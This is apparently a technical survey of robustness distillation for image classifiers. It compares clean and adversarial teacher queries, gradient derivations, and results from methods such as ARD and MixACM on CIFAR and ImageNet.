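# Querying a robust teacher on clean or adversarial inputs in robustness distillation

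## Adversarial training, distillation and the two inputs to choose

Robustness distillation trains image classifiers to resist deliberate, barely visible tampering with their inputs. A student network learns to imitate a teacher network that already resists such tampering. The method combines two older techniques, adversarial training and knowledge distillation, and this creates a choice that neither has on its own. Each training image has an original and a tampered version, and the designer must decide which version to give each network. There is fairly broad agreement that the student needs tampered images, but no such agreement about which version the teacher should receive.

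### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that a network misclassifies even though it differs very little from one the network classifies correctly. Croce and Hein (2020) give the usual formal definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. If a classifier labels an image x correctly, an adversarial example for x is any valid image within a distance ε of x that the classifier puts in a different class. Work on robustness distillation nearly always measures distance by the largest change to any single colour value (the ℓ∞ norm), so an attacker may alter every pixel at once but can't change any colour value by more than ε.

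Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive these numbers divided by 255. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets each value move up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, and a limit of 2/255 allows 2 levels, less than 1%. Changes this small are enough to make an undefended network fail. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, that correctly classified 94.75% of clean test images but 0.0% under attack at 8/255.

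The standard way to find these images is projected gradient descent (PGD). It is designed to raise the network's loss, the number that training normally lowers. For a classifier, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class.

1. Start from x plus a small random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, which gives the direction of change that raises the loss.
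3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, and go back to step 2.

One round is x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(θ, x_t, y))), where θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and Π is the clipping. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used 7 rounds during training, with steps of 2 levels and a limit of 8, and 20 rounds for their hardest test (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, 2017).

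The same paper set out adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the change δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it uses the attacked image x' = x + δ with the correct label. The two alternate, so the attack always targets the latest weights. Danskin's theorem guarantees that lowering the loss at the attacked image also lowers the worst-case loss over all possible attacked images, provided the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Real networks satisfy neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss fell steadily anyway.

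Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under the 20-round attack. The same wide architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, still describe it as the most effective empirical defence now available. It also suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls while training accuracy keeps rising.

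Adversarial training also requires large networks. The classifier has to correctly label every image in a box around each training point, which takes a more complicated boundary between classes than separating the points alone. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some put every image in the same class, although the same networks worked with ordinary training.

### How the field keeps score

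Standard accuracy is the share of clean test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is harder to measure, because a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. PGD, for example, is known to sometimes fail when a network assigns almost all its probability to the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy can then round to zero, and the attack stalls even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

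Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to deal with this. It runs four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the network without using gradients. An image counts towards AutoAttack accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack almost always found less robustness than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it lowered the figure by more than 10%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then made it the basis of *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard from which many robust teachers come. AutoAttack accuracy is still an upper estimate, since a better attack could fool the model on more images. Certified training aims to prove robustness instead.

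The leaderboard's most commonly reported task is CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks this strong are unrealistic, because even simple detectors catch them almost perfectly, and that results on such small images generalize poorly to larger ones. These are fair objections to using the scores to predict security in use, but they matter less when comparing two students evaluated with the same test.

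Three datasets recur, with sizes as given by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CARD*:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels, in 10 classes.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes, so far fewer examples of each.
- TinyImageNet has images of 64 × 64 pixels, with 500 training images per class; some papers, CARD among them, use only ten of its classes.

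### Knowledge distillation

The second ingredient, distillation, originally had a purpose unrelated to attacks. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used it to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one that takes little compute to run. They started from the idea that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers are informative. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot, which an ordinary label of "BMW" doesn't show.

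A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit z_i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities and makes the small ones visible. Suppose the logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 6, 2 and 0. The probabilities are about 0.98, 0.018 and 0.002 at T = 1, and about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at T = 4. The student trains to reproduce this full list of probabilities, called the soft label, at the same temperature, either in place of the correct answer or alongside it. The soft-label gradients shrink with 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply that part of the loss by T² to keep it in balance with the rest. The temperature varies widely in robustness work. Goldblum and colleagues used 30 on CIFAR-10, while Melis, Martínez Del Rincón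 and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, left it at 1.

The usual measure of how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

It is zero when the two lists agree, and it grows fastest where the teacher's probability is high and the student's is low. Melis and colleagues point out that with a plain label the loss keeps falling however far the correct logit rises above the others, whereas a soft label sets a finite best gap between any two logits, log(p_i / p_j). For the BMW and the garbage truck that gap is 4, the same as the teacher's, and a larger gap raises the loss.

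In Hinton and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A small network made 146 when trained on labels alone and 74 when also trained on the large network's soft labels. They also removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single number, its bias for that class. It had learned their shape only from how much other digits resembled them.

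A designer can train the student to match the teacher's features instead of its outputs. Features are a network's internal activations, usually those just before the last layer. The loss is the squared distance ‖h_S − h_T‖² between the student's features h_S and the teacher's h_T. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) matches features this way. Features provide more numbers per image than ten class probabilities, but they must have the same length in both networks, or an extra layer must convert one to the other. The student's last layer also still has to learn the classes from labels.

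### Why distil robustness

The most obvious reason to distill robustness is that phones and embedded devices need small networks, and adversarial training works worst on those. In Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, the larger teacher, a WideResNet, had about 46.2 million parameters, and the student, a MobileNetV2, had about 2.3 million. The student used about 1.4% as much arithmetic per image as the teacher.

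A network of a given size also tends to become more robust with a teacher than without one. In Li and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with standard PGD adversarial training reached 48.04% AutoAttack accuracy, while ResNet-18 students distilled from a WideResNet-34-10 teacher reached between 50.01% and 53.10%. The gain is smaller over the best training method without a teacher, which also reached 50.01%. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18s scored 22.69% to 26.04% without a teacher and 26.42% to 29.00% with one.

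These gains depend heavily on the teacher, and a more robust teacher does not reliably produce a more robust student. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) distilled a ResNet-18 from a teacher with 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy and got a student with 44.07%. A teacher with 56.94% produced a student with 52.21%. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that uses no teacher, gave 46.46%, more than distillation from the more robust teacher did.

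Shorter training time is the weakest of the motives. Goldblum and colleagues measured 41.09 hours for adversarial training of the small network and 5.13 hours for distilling into it on clean images. But distillation that also attacks the student took 41.06 hours, practically the same as adversarial training, because running PGD takes nearly all the time. A faster variant, which updates the attack and the student's weights in the same pass, still trains on attacked images and took just over 5 hours. Both faster forms of distillation produced less robust students. With the same WideResNet teacher, the student's accuracy under PGD was 50.42% with the full method, 37.07% at best with the fast variant, and 21.69% with distillation on clean images.

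### Which input for the student, which for the teacher

Phrases like "distillation on adversarial examples" combine two separate decisions: which image the student trains on, and which image the teacher runs on to produce the student's target. Lee and Chung (2026) write that the student learns to "match the softened probability distributions of a robust teacher on adversarially perturbed inputs", which a reader could easily take to mean that both networks receive the attacked image. In the loss they analyse, only the student does, and the teacher's probabilities come from the original image.

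Running the teacher on x is a clean query, and running it on x' an adversarial query. With S for the student's probabilities and T now for the teacher's, the main combinations are these:

| Student trains on | Teacher runs on | Loss when matching outputs | What the loss rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) | Agreement on original images only |
| x' | x | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x')) | Giving, under attack, the teacher's output for the original |
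| x' | x' | KL(T(x') ‖ S(x')) | Agreement on the same attacked image |
| x | x' | KL(T(x') ‖ S(x)) | Giving, on the original, the teacher's output under attack |
| x and x' | x | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) + KL(T(x) ‖ S(x')) | One clean target for both versions |
| x and x' | x and x' | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) + KL(T(x') ‖ S(x')) | Agreement on each version separately |

When a loss has two terms, a designer can weight them unequally. The same combinations exist for features, for instance ‖h_S(x') − h_T(x)‖². The fourth row, which matches the student's output on a clean image to the teacher's output on an adversarial one, is included mostly for completeness. None of the losses that Lee and Chung (2025) or Melis and colleagues tabulate takes that form, and it is hard to see why anyone would want it.

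The student's input makes a large difference by itself. Melis and colleagues gave the teacher clean images throughout and varied only the student's training input, using CIFAR-10 and the same architecture for both networks. With a limit of 8/255, the teacher had 42.48% AutoAttack accuracy, while the student trained on x had 0.52% and the student trained on x' had 41.64%. At 2/255, the student trained on x kept more accuracy, at 30.72%, but was still far below the teacher's 72.41% and the 73.62% of the student trained on x'.

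Earlier results were more favorable to clean images. Goldblum and colleagues found that a MobileNetV2 distilled only on clean images from a ResNet-18 teacher had 38.21% accuracy under PGD, compared with the teacher's 44.46%. When the teacher was an adversarially trained WideResNet with 45.75% accuracy, the student had only 5.46%. Clean images alone can evidently transfer some robustness, but not reliably.

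None of this shows which input the teacher should receive, since it received x in all of those runs. The two queries also differ in practice. The original images do not depend on the student, so a designer can compute the teacher's outputs for them once and store them. The attacked image changes whenever the student's weights change, so an adversarial query needs a new pass through the teacher at every training step. The attack also normally targets the student's weights, so the teacher receives a transfer attack, an image built to fool a different network, which may or may not change the teacher's output much.

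## What the teacher's input changes in the student's loss

When the student always trains on the attacked image x', the teacher's input affects only p, the target the student has to match in the loss KL(p ‖ S(x')). A clean query sets p = T(x), and an adversarial query sets p = T(x'). The target can also blend the teacher's output with the correct label. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, use p = αT(x') + (1 − α)y, where y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Their most robust student had α = 0.8.

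KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters, and papers write it both ways. Melis and colleagues put the target first, as above. Goldblum and colleagues write the same loss with the student first, as KL(S(x'), T(x)), and so do Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*. Taken literally, the student-first formula is a different quantity with a different gradient. The order probably comes from PyTorch's *KLDivLoss* function, which takes the model's output first and the target second but computes the divergence with the target first. Its documentation notes that this argument order differs from the usual mathematical notation. A student-first formula in these papers therefore probably means KL(T ‖ S).

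### The gradient on the student's logits

The choice of target reaches the student through the gradient of the loss with respect to its logits z_i. To derive it, first split the logarithm:

KL(p ‖ S) = Σ_j p_j log p_j − Σ_j p_j log S_j

The first sum doesn't involve the student, so it contributes no gradient. In the second, the softmax gives log S_j = z_j − log Σ_k exp(z_k). Since the probabilities in p add up to one, the loss becomes

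KL(p ‖ S) = constant − Σ_j p_j z_j + log Σ_k exp(z_k)

and its derivative with respect to z_i is

∂KL/∂z_i = S_i(x') − p_i

So the gradient for each class is just the student's probability minus the target's. Training moves against the gradient, which means that a negative value raises the logit. (A temperature τ other than 1 softens both probabilities and divides the difference by τ.)

Melis and colleagues prove this for p = T(x), holding x' and the teacher's output fixed. But the same algebra works for any p that sums to one and stays constant during the weight update, even if p didn't come from the original image. An adversarial query meets the second condition because training holds x' fixed while updating the weights, although T(x') changes from one step to the next.

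Suppose an image has three possible classes and the first is correct. The teacher outputs (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) on the original image and (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) on the attacked one, so the attack lowers its confidence in the correct class without changing its prediction. The student outputs (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) on the attacked image, wrongly predicting the second class.

| Target | Probabilities | Gradient on the logits | Loss | Best logit gap, class 1 over class 2 |
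|---|---|---|---|---|
| T(x) | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (−0.30, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.189 | 1.25 |
| T(x') | (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) | (−0.05, 0.05, 0) | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 T(x') + 0.2 y | (0.56, 0.32, 0.12) | (−0.16, 0.13, 0.03) | 0.053 | 0.56 |
| y alone | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.60, 0.45, 0.15) | 0.916 | no limit |

The clean query pulls the correct class up six times as hard as the adversarial query does. Under the adversarial query, this student can learn almost nothing more from the image, even though it still misclassifies it. The mixture falls in between. Its gradient is 0.8 times the adversarial-query gradient plus 0.2 times the plain-label gradient, so the label contributes 0.12 of the total pull of 0.16 on the correct class.

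Training turns these logit gradients into weight gradients by multiplying them by the derivatives of the student's logits with respect to its weights, which are the same for every row of the table. The comparison therefore also holds for a single weight update, but not for a whole training run, because two students with different targets soon have different weights and face different attacks. The same is true of feature matching, where the gradient of ‖h_S(x') − h‖² with respect to the student's features is 2(h_S(x') − h) for whichever teacher features h the designer chooses.

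### Where the loss stops pulling

The gradient is zero only when S(x') = p. Undoing the softmax gives z_i = log p_i + c, where c is the same for every class, and subtracting two such logits gives the finite gap from the BMW example, log(p_i / p_j). Melis and colleagues prove this as a lemma about clean queries, but the proof works for any soft target whose probabilities are all above zero. A softmax output always meets that condition, so clean and adversarial queries both set a finite gap, as does a mixture with any α above zero, but the plain label does not.

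The size of the gap matters because the student never imitates the teacher exactly. Melis and colleagues also show that if the teacher classifies x correctly, and each of the student's logits on x' differs from the teacher's corresponding logit on x by less than half the teacher's smallest margin on x, then the student must classify x' correctly. The same argument works when the teacher runs on x', provided it classifies x' correctly. In the example, the student can be off by up to 0.63 on every logit under the clean query and still choose the right class, but by only 0.06 under the adversarial query. This larger tolerance is an advantage of the clean query for a small student that can't match its teacher closely, at least on images where the attack shrinks the teacher's margin.

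A finite gap can still be large. If a teacher gives the correct class 0.999 and some wrong class 0.0005, the best gap is 7.6. Lee and Chung (2026) prove that confident targets can harm the student on images it cannot learn robustly. Such targets force the student to memorise noise, which eventually overpowers what it has learned and causes robust overfitting. Uncertain targets on the same images suppress this memorisation.

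Blending the correct label into a soft target makes the target more confident, so it may have the same drawback. Lee and Chung (2025) tested this by adding increasing amounts of the true label to one robust teacher's outputs. The more they added, the more the student's predictions under attack depended on the particular training data, and this variability was associated with robust overfitting.

### How far apart the two targets can be

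If one subtracts the adversarial-query gradient from the clean-query gradient, the student drops out:

[S(x') − T(x)] − [S(x') − T(x')] = T(x') − T(x)

The two queries differ only by the change in the teacher's output between the original and the attacked image, which is (−0.25, 0.20, 0.05) in the example.

The triangle inequality gives a similar result for the loss. A detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route, so for any true distance d,

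|d(T(x), S(x')) − d(T(x'), S(x'))| ≤ d(T(x), T(x'))

Let d be the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. In the example, d is 0.60 between the student's output and the clean target, 0.10 between the student's output and the adversarial target, and 0.50 between the two targets, so the bound holds with equality. If a teacher gives the same output on x and x', the student's loss is the same whichever input the teacher receives.

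KL divergence is not a true distance, and the example violates the triangle inequality. The divergence from T(x) to S(x') is 0.189, but the two steps through T(x') add up to 0.130 + 0.006 = 0.136. The bound therefore doesn't apply directly to the KL loss. Pinsker's inequality, ½‖P − Q‖₁² ≤ KL(P ‖ Q), provides a partial link, since it guarantees that a small KL loss also means small absolute differences. The result for gradients applies to KL without modification. If the teacher is perfectly stable, the choice of input doesn't matter under KL either, because identical targets give identical losses.

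Real robust teachers vary widely in stability. Lee and Chung (2025) measured the share of attacks crafted against the student on CIFAR-10 training images that also worked against the teacher. The shares for four robust teachers were 98.1%, 67.7%, 19.9% and 14.9%. The teacher with the highest share resists AutoAttack on more than half of the test images, so an attack must be able to count as working without changing the teacher's predicted class.

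The less the attacks moved the outputs of these four teachers, the worse their students did, with AutoAttack accuracy falling from 52.21% to 41.08%. All four students learned from clean queries. Adversarial queries would probably not have helped the weakest two much. Their teachers stayed confident and close to the true label even under attack, so the clean and adversarial targets must have been nearly the same on most images.

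The distance between the targets also changes during training. In *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) tracked an adversarially trained teacher on CIFAR-10. As distillation went on, the teacher's accuracy on the student's attacked images fell, and the number of images it classified correctly in the original but incorrectly under attack kept rising. They think this happens because a more robust student produces harder attacks, which the teacher was not trained on. The choice of input should therefore matter more later in training.

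### Flattening and copying

With a clean query, the loss is zero for every possible attack only if S(x') = T(x) everywhere in the box around x. The student's output would have to be constant there, which the teacher's output is not. The loss therefore favors a student whose output varies less around x than the teacher's. Goldblum and colleagues chose the clean query by analogy with adversarial training, treating the teacher's output on the original image as the ground truth that the student has to reproduce under attack.

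If the teacher receives the adversarial input x', the loss is zero when S(x') = T(x'). The ideal student therefore copies the teacher's function, including where attacks weaken it. Maroto and colleagues see this as an advantage because the loss trains the student to match the teacher exactly in the regions that matter for robustness.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, draw the same contrast for adversarial training without a teacher, using the true class probabilities of the data in the teacher's place. They call the flat ideal local invariance and the copying ideal local equivariance, and they argue that flatness is an overcorrection. The correct class of an image shouldn't change within a small box, but the probabilities of the classes may. If they do, even a model that output the true probabilities everywhere would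 not minimise the flat loss.

Pang and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional problem with known true probabilities. A small network trained on the flat loss did not converge to those probabilities, while one trained on the equivariant loss came very close. They also prove a version of the triangle bound, in which the two losses differ by at most the amount that the true probabilities vary within the box. In the toy problem, that amount was about 0.12. Once the flat loss fell below it, the equivariant loss began to rise again, which they offer as one possible explanation of robust overfitting.

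The true probabilities at x' are unknown for real images, so Pang and colleagues could not minimise the equivariant loss directly. Distillation can use the teacher's output T(x') instead, which takes only one forward pass, but this output can differ from the true probabilities. Their argument supports copying T(x') only where the teacher's confidence drops because the image has become more ambiguous. Where it drops because the attack exploits a weakness in the teacher, flattening the student's predictions around x is a correction rather than an overcorrection. The second case seems more common, since a perturbation of 8/255 leaves the picture practically unchanged to a person.

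The contrast is clearest when the teacher has no robustness to pass on. Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 student on clean-query targets from a WideResNet that had only ordinary training. The student reached 42.87% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 0.0% for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training. It can hardly have inherited this robustness from the teacher, so the gain must have come from training it to match the teacher's clean output under attack. The targets were still poor, since the same student reached 47.88% with correct labels that had a little probability spread over the other classes, and 51.49% with a robust teacher.

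Maroto and colleagues tried both queries with ordinarily trained ResNet-18 teachers. With the clean query, the student reached 46.11% AutoAttack accuracy, close to the 46.99% of adversarial training without a teacher. The clean-query loss also had a term for original images, as it did in the experiment by Zi and colleagues. With the adversarial query, the result depended heavily on α, which sets the share of the correct label in the target. The student reached 44.63% at α = 0.5 and 39.80% at α = 0.6, and it was not robust at high values of α.

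Much of this drop may occur because the mixed target can favour the wrong class. Suppose an attack fools the teacher completely, so that T(x') puts all its probability on one wrong class. The mixed target then gives that class α and the correct class 1 − α. When α is above 0.5, the wrong class has the larger share, and the gradient pushes the student towards it. Attacks on the student seldom fool a robust teacher that badly. With a robust teacher, Maroto and colleagues could leave out the label entirely and still get a student more robust than its teacher.

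## Methods that query the teacher on clean inputs

Methods that query the teacher on the clean input x use T(x) as the target, but they differ in what the student trains on. The version that needs the least compute runs both networks on the original image and generates no attacks during distillation. Most later methods attack the student's input and keep the teacher on the original.

### Clean images for both networks

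Goldblum and colleagues began in 2019 by asking whether a student could inherit robustness without ever training on an attacked image. They used the loss KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) with no ordinary labels, and tested the students with 20-step PGD at 8/255. As a control, they distilled from a ResNet-18 that had only ordinary training, and its students had 0.0% accuracy under attack. With robust teachers the results varied enormously:

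| Dataset | Teacher | Student | Teacher, clean / PGD | Student, clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 76.54% / 44.46% | 76.13% / 40.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | MobileNetV2 | 76.54% / 44.46% | 76.86% / 38.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, adversarial training | MobileNetV2 | 84.41% / 45.75% | 92.49% / 5.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, TRADES | MobileNetV2 | 84.92% / 56.61% | 85.60% / 21.69% |
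| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, adversarial training | MobileNetV2 | 59.90% / 28.36% | 25.54% / 1.30% |

Students of the ResNet-18 teacher kept 86% to 90% of its robust accuracy, and training them took roughly as much compute as ordinary training. The adversarially trained WideResNet teacher was slightly more robust, but its student kept about 12% of its robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the student kept under 5% and also had poor accuracy on clean images.

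Even the good result was sensitive to adding the correct labels to the loss. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the labels a weight of 1%, the accuracy of the ResNet-18's MobileNetV2 student under PGD fell from 38.21% to 28.36%. A weight of 5% reduced it to 9.65%, while clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 91.58%. On CIFAR-100, the same 5% weight restored the student's clean accuracy to 75.94% but reduced its robust accuracy to 0.02%.

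This is unsurprising, because the loss constrains the student's output only at the training images and not in the boxes around them. Many functions agree with the teacher on 50,000 images, but only some of them change slowly near those images. Whether training finds one of these depends on how much the teacher's outputs reveal about its behaviour elsewhere and on which functions the student's architecture favours.

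Training on more images makes the student more robust. A MobileNetV2 student reached 32.05% accuracy under PGD without random crops and flips, and 38.21% with both. Adding adversarial images crafted against the teacher raised this only to 38.33%, probably because attacks on the teacher miss most of the student's own weaknesses, which also change as the student trains.

The method also transferred little robustness on larger images. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of full-sized photographs, with a perturbation limit of only 0.003, which is less than 1/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 teacher had 59.4% accuracy under PGD, while its ResNet-18 student had 1.5%. The paper's remedy was to also align the two networks' gradients with respect to the input pixels. This gives the student information about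 how the teacher responds to small changes around each image, which matching outputs on the clean images alone does not provide.

### What the teacher's clean outputs have to contain

Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) conducted the most careful study of clean-only distillation, *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*. They distilled a ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and varied how long the teacher had trained. They measured robustness with the first two attacks in AutoAttack, both of which are versions of PGD.

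A student distilled from a teacher taken after 20 epochs (passes through the training set) reached nearly 40% robust accuracy, while one distilled from a teacher taken after 200 epochs reached 0%, even though the later teacher was still robust. On the training images, the gap between the later teacher's largest logit and the next one had grown to resemble that of an ordinarily trained network, but on test images the gap stayed small. Seguin and colleagues attribute the student's failure to this difference, since distillation uses only the training images. The teacher has overfitted to those images, so its soft labels for them are nearly as uninformative as plain labels.

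Seguin and colleagues also compared two distillation losses, the usual KL divergence between probabilities and the L1 distance between logits, Σ_i |z_i^S − z_i^T|, where S and T mark the student and teacher. L1 consistently transferred more robustness, and the difference was 25 percentage points with the teacher from epoch 100.

For example, suppose a confident teacher's leading logit is 8 and two unlikely classes have logits of −2 and −4. Their probabilities are about 0.00005 and 0.000006, so the difference between them has almost no effect on the KL loss, whereas the L1 loss counts it as 2. Seguin and colleagues compare this effect to that of a higher temperature, which needs tuning.

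They then deliberately corrupted the teacher's logits to find out which parts the robustness depended on. The teacher, taken from epoch 40, had 74.0% clean and 41.5% robust accuracy.

| What the student had to match | Student's clean accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's logits, unchanged | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| The largest logit in place, the other nine shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
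| The same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| The teacher's values, in a non-robust network's class order | 87.86% | 0.00% |

The teacher misclassified 19.6% of its training images, and Seguin and colleagues corrected these errors by swapping two logits so that the true class ranked first. This removed nearly all the robustness that had survived the shuffling. The student had been learning which classes resemble one another from the teacher's errors, and with the other logits shuffled, it had no other source for this information. The student needed the seven largest logits for each image in their correct positions to come within 1% of the full transfer.

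These findings probably explain why the WideResNet produced a poor student in 2019. That student classified 92.49% of clean images correctly, 8 points more than its teacher and close to the 93.53% of a MobileNetV2 distilled from the non-robust ResNet-18. With clean accuracy so far above its teacher's, the student was hardly imitating it. The WideResNet had presumably fitted its training images so well that its soft labels were effectively the correct labels.

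The successful ResNet-18 teacher had only 76.54% clean accuracy, close to that of Seguin and colleagues' network at epoch 40. Zi and colleagues got over 83% from the same architecture with standard adversarial training. The successful teacher may have worked well because it was not fully trained, but that doesn't explain why the CIFAR-100 student performed poorly on every measure.

### Transferring activations without attacks

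Clean-only distillation can do much better when the student matches more than the teacher's ten outputs. *MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) runs both networks on blends of two training images, λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j, where λ is random between 0 and 1. Blending images and labels this way is known as mixup. It needs no attack and gives the student many more inputs on which to match the teacher.

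At each blend the student matches the teacher's activated channel maps. A convolutional network processes an image through blocks of layers, and each block produces a set of channels, which are grids recording where some pattern occurs. Awais and colleagues take the largest value in each channel as a measure of how active it is, and collect these values into a vector a. For each block the loss is

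‖ a_T / ‖a_T‖ − a_S / ‖a_S‖ ‖²

where dividing by the length of each vector removes differences in overall scale. The method adds this up over the blocks and combines it with a soft-label loss and an ordinary loss on the mixed labels. If the two networks have different numbers of channels, a pooling step resizes the vector.

The rationale is that attacks activate channels that clean images of the same class rarely activate, and that adversarial training suppresses those channels. A student that shares the teacher's activation pattern should then inherit the suppression. Awais and colleagues also prove that mixup losses can upper-bound the corresponding adversarial losses. The proof covers only two-class problems and fully connected networks, under some further assumptions, so for image classifiers it is more a motivation than a guarantee.

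On CIFAR-10 a WideResNet-34-10 student reached 90.76% clean accuracy and 53.93% AutoAttack accuracy. The same architecture trained with TRADES had 84.92% and 53.08%. Matching AutoAttack robustness with nearly 6 points more clean accuracy, and without computing one attack in the student's training, is a remarkable result. Awais and colleagues took the method apart under 100-step PGD:

| Part of the method used | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
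|---|---|---|
| Soft labels only | 89.38% | 0.21% |
| Channel maps only | 92.87% | 48.38% |
| Channel maps and soft labels | 91.17% | 49.53% |
| Channel maps and mixup | 92.50% | 52.29% |
| All three | 90.76% | 56.65% |

So nearly all the robustness comes from the internal activations. Those in the middle of the network matter most. Matching only the middle block gave 39.37%, compared with 33.13% for the last block and 17.24% for an early one.

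The method also worked on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 student. With additional random distortions of the training images, the student had 48.44% accuracy under 100-step PGD at 2/255, compared with 43.40% for a faster form of adversarial training.

However, MixACM works poorly on small students. A WideResNet-16-5, about 12% of its teacher's size, reached 36.95% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 48.11% from adversarial training without a teacher. A tiny WideResNet-10-1 reached 1.15%, compared with 38.85% from adversarial training. This is a serious limitation because small networks are the main reason to distil robustness. MixACM shows that clean images can transfer a lot of robustness to a student with enough capacity to reproduce the teacher's internal activity, but may transfer almost none to a student with too little capacity.

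### ARD: attack the student, leave the teacher alone

Goldblum and colleagues' own answer to the failures of clean-only distillation was Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), which became the model for most later methods. With the target written first, the loss is

α t² KL(T(x) ‖ S(x')) + (1 − α) CE(S(x), y)

where t is the temperature, CE is the cross-entropy, and α sets the balance between imitating the teacher and classifying clean images. By default α is 1, so the second term vanishes. Training on each batch of images then goes as follows:

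1. Attack the current student with 10 steps of PGD, starting from a random point and looking for the x' that most raises its cross-entropy on the correct label.
2. Run the student on x' and take the teacher's output for x, either freshly computed or from storage.
3. Compute the loss and update the student's weights.

The correct label still guides the attack in step 1 even when the loss doesn't include it. Storing the teacher's outputs is complicated by the random crops and flips used in training, because the output differs a little for each version of an image. One has to store several outputs per image or accept an average, as Seguin and colleagues did in their experiments.

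With the ResNet-18 teacher, the MobileNetV2 student's accuracy under PGD rose from 38.21% to 50.22%, above the teacher's 44.46%. The student was also more accurate on clean images, at 79.47% compared with the teacher's 76.54%. The difference in architecture can't fully explain why the student outperformed its teacher, since a ResNet-18 distilled into another ResNet-18 reached 51.21%.

Distillation raised the MobileNetV2 student's robust accuracy by about 3.3 points over the 46.90% it reached with adversarial training and no teacher. The student beat its ResNet-18 teacher by nearly 6 points, partly because that teacher was weak. When the teacher was also a MobileNetV2, the gain was only about 1 point, to 47.95%. Zi and colleagues later found that students were slightly more robust than their teachers under AutoAttack as well.

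ARD also produced robust students where clean-only distillation had failed. On CIFAR-100, with α = 0.93, the MobileNetV2 student had 27.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 1.30% for clean-only distillation, 22.80% for adversarial training without a teacher, and 28.36% for the teacher itself. On CIFAR-10, the student of the TRADES WideResNet still outperformed adversarial training even under PGD with 1,000 steps (49.98% against 46.51%).

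Most of the robustness comes from training the student on adversarial inputs, as with Zi and colleagues' non-robust teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues ran ARD with ordinarily trained teachers, the MobileNetV2 students reached 44.61% and 42.51% robust accuracy, compared with 46.90% with plain labels and just over 50% with the two robust teachers.

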